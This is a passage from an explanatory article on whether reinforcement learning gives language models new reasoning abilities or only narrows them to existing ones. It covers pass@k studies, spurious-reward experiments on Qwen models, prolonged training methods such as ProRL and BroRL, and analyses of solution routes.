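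Later studies have repeated the basic finding. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training, but the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. The paper also reports that longer training can modestly improve reasoning, beyond bringing out what the model could already do.

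### Rewards from a coin toss

If training mainly selects among existing abilities, even a meaningless reward might improve a model by strengthening a habit that happens to be useful. Choshen and colleagues had seen a small effect of this kind when they gave a translation system a constant reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a far larger one in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with various others. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on 500 problems from MATH.

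| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 61% of the answers with code and 28% of the others. Training on the coin toss raised the share of answers with code above 90%. When Shao and colleagues had the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4%.

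Rewards assigned by coin toss favour no answer on average, so Shao and colleagues looked for what else could be steering the training and identified GRPO's clipping. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, a token that starts at 0.9 reaches the lower limit at 0.72 but can never reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08. Clipping therefore blocks some updates that would make a common token less likely, but none that would make it more likely. When the team removed clipping, accuracy no longer rose reliably.

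In other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, random and incorrect rewards mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correct reward worked clearly better than the weaker rewards on AIME 2025, an exam written after the model's training data was collected. The weaker rewards changed accuracy on that exam by between −0.4 and 4.5 percentage points.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. One alternative explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, when given the first 60% of each of the 500 MATH problems, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly created calculation problems instead, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

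Memorised problems can't be the whole explanation if other model families also benefit. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that meaningless rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, even though it almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo, Qwen and Llama models on random strings of tokens with random rewards. The outcome depended strongly on whether the prompt also included instructions for solving a mathematics problem. This suggests that the instructions brought out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

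These experiments are a good reason to distrust any new training method tested only on Qwen models. They don't show that a correct reward does no more than a random one, since with correct rewards the share of answers containing code rose at first, then fell as the model became better at reasoning in words. Shao and colleagues write in the 2026 revision of their abstract that the gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

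### Training for thousands of steps

Yue and colleagues followed a run of 450 steps, while R1-Zero's lasted 10,400. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA argued that most experiments stopped too early. Using a method they called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), they trained for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks that a program can check.

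A model's outputs tend to become less varied over long training runs, so the method has several safeguards. It keeps a KL penalty but replaces the reference model with the current policy every 200 to 500 steps, so that the penalty doesn't hold the policy near an outdated starting point. It also raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets the probability of rare tokens increase more in each update.

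NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that both pass@1 and pass@k rose over thousands of training steps. The trained model often succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had always failed. This contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning can only narrow the range of problems a model can solve. But the starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so some of the new successes may come from reasoning that it had already learned from R1 but could not yet use reliably.

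NVIDIA says the improvement stopped after several thousand steps, when the team "hit a wall", and that more training could even make the model worse. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, attributed this to the small number of attempts at each problem. Probabilities must add up to one, so an update that strengthens the sampled answers can weaken correct answers that the model didn't sample. A solution with a probability of 1% is missing from most groups of 16 attempts, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512.

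They therefore continued training the stalled model with 512 attempts per problem, and compared this with continuing as before.

| Further training | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |

The larger groups did better in less time, but across more than 10,000 results, the two methods differed in pass@1 by only a third of a percentage point. The experiment supports the idea that the plateau came partly from the method, but it doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

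Another way to widen a model's range is to give it guidance from a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, adds teacher guidance on those problems, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate the new methods. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Since the new ideas come from the teacher, this result agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about imitation.

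### Fewer routes, some of them unfamiliar

Pass@k measures whether a model solves a problem, not how. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined both in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem.

They then had the Qwen model answer 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, 16 times each before training and 16 times each after. A language model described the main method in each answer. It then grouped these descriptions into routes, without being told which version of Qwen had written each answer or whether the answer was correct. Answers that differed only in notation, wording or mistakes counted as the same route, while simplifying an equation and searching through all cases counted as different routes.

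The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model. One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers whose positions in a list are at least a given distance apart. The base model used three routes, including comparing every pair and searching a sorted list. The trained model searched a sorted list in all 16 answers.

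However, 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers, or 12.7%, used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one question, the base model compared positions in a text one pair at a time in all 16 answers, while the trained model used a binary search in 11 of its 16.

Sixteen answers from the base model are too few to show that a route is new. If the base model takes a route 5% of the time, 44% of 16-answer sets will not include it. A second set from the base model would also contain some routes that the first lacked, so part of the 12.7% is chance. Much of the rest may be rare routes that training made common.

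Cheng and colleagues also measured coverage with 1,024 answers to each problem. The table shows the Qwen model before and after training on mathematics.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 73% | 87% | 98% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% | 33% | 90% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% | 24% | 77% | 83% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 37% | 46% | 100% | 97% |
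| CodeContests (programming) | 20% | 26% | 63% | 64% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 4% | 10% | 34% | 51% |

The largest gain in coverage came on BoxNet, where the model has to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. The base model rarely succeeded at this, and the training included only mathematics problems. In mathematics, pass@1024 more often fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. The fall on the AIME 2024 comes from two problems. The base model solved one in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in just one, while the trained model never solved either. The rise on the AIME 2025 also comes from two problems. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so a model that keeps guessing will eventually pick the right option, and the base model's 100% is weak evidence that it knows the science.

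Individual problems give clearer evidence of both gains and losses. On one BoxNet problem, the Gemma model went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. The base model's true success rate was very probably below 0.3%, so training very probably made success at least 250 times as likely. A Qwen model trained on both mathematics and programming got worse on one CodeContests problem. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the numbers first. The trained model never solved it because all its programs were too slow.

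### How choosing a route can widen or narrow coverage

To explain these results, Cheng and colleagues split each answer into two decisions. The model first picks a route $z$ for problem $x$, then carries it out to produce an answer $y$:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

Training on one problem changes the choice of route on others, and the effect is greater the more similar the problems look to the model. For a new problem, let $S$ be the set of routes with the most support from similar training problems, and $M$ the set of routes that actually work. If training runs to completion with a very small KL penalty, the chance of picking a working route becomes

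$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)},$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the base model's probabilities for this problem. Training discards every route outside $S$, and the remaining routes keep their original proportions.

Suppose the base model guesses in 99.96% of its attempts at a new problem, uses algebra in 0.03% and lists every case in 0.01%. Only listing the cases works, and the model always does this correctly, so pass@1000 is about 10%. If training on similar problems rewards algebra and listing equally, the model stops guessing, uses algebra in 75% of its attempts and lists the cases in 25%, which raises pass@1000 to almost 100%. If training rewards only algebra, the model never lists the cases and pass@1000 falls to zero.

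The same mechanism can thus produce both the rise on BoxNet and the loss on CodeContests without the model needing a new route. It may also explain why coverage rises mainly where the base model rarely succeeds. If the base model already solves nearly every problem within 1,024 attempts, coverage can fall a lot but can barely rise.

The theory shows that selection among existing routes would be enough to explain these results. But it assumes a fixed list of routes from the start, so it doesn't establish whether real models develop new ones. Real training also changes how well a model carries out a route, and a long solution may combine familiar steps in an order that the base model would almost never produce.

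### What a rare success is worth

Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomically large number of attempts, even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. By that standard, no training could add an ability. It would be odd to say that AlphaZero learned nothing about Go just because a program that plays random legal moves has some chance of playing a brilliant game.

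The number of attempts a model needs matters a great deal in practice. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, each 10,000 tokens long. A solution then takes 10 billion tokens on average, and someone has to find it among a million candidates. A program can do this for a formal proof, but nobody can do it for a business plan. If training raises the success rate to one in two, the average falls to 20,000 tokens.

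Greater reliability on short steps can also make long tasks possible. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. The model could already do each step, but completing the whole task is in practice a new ability. For an agent whose work takes hundreds of steps, making existing skills reliable may help more than learning a new one.

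The loss of coverage matters in practice too. Someone who can check answers automatically and run thousands of attempts, as in a search for a proof, may do better with a model that tries more routes. Narrowing can also hold back later training, because reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem the model has stopped solving.

In 2026, AI models proved theorems that had been open problems. They could not have copied these proofs from their pretraining text, because nobody had written them before, but a new proof can still use only familiar techniques. Developers have not published how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning, and better pretraining and more attempts may also have contributed. Giving the pretrained version of such a model the same problems and the same number of attempts would help show how much reinforcement learning added, but outside researchers can't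 do this unless developers give them access to it.
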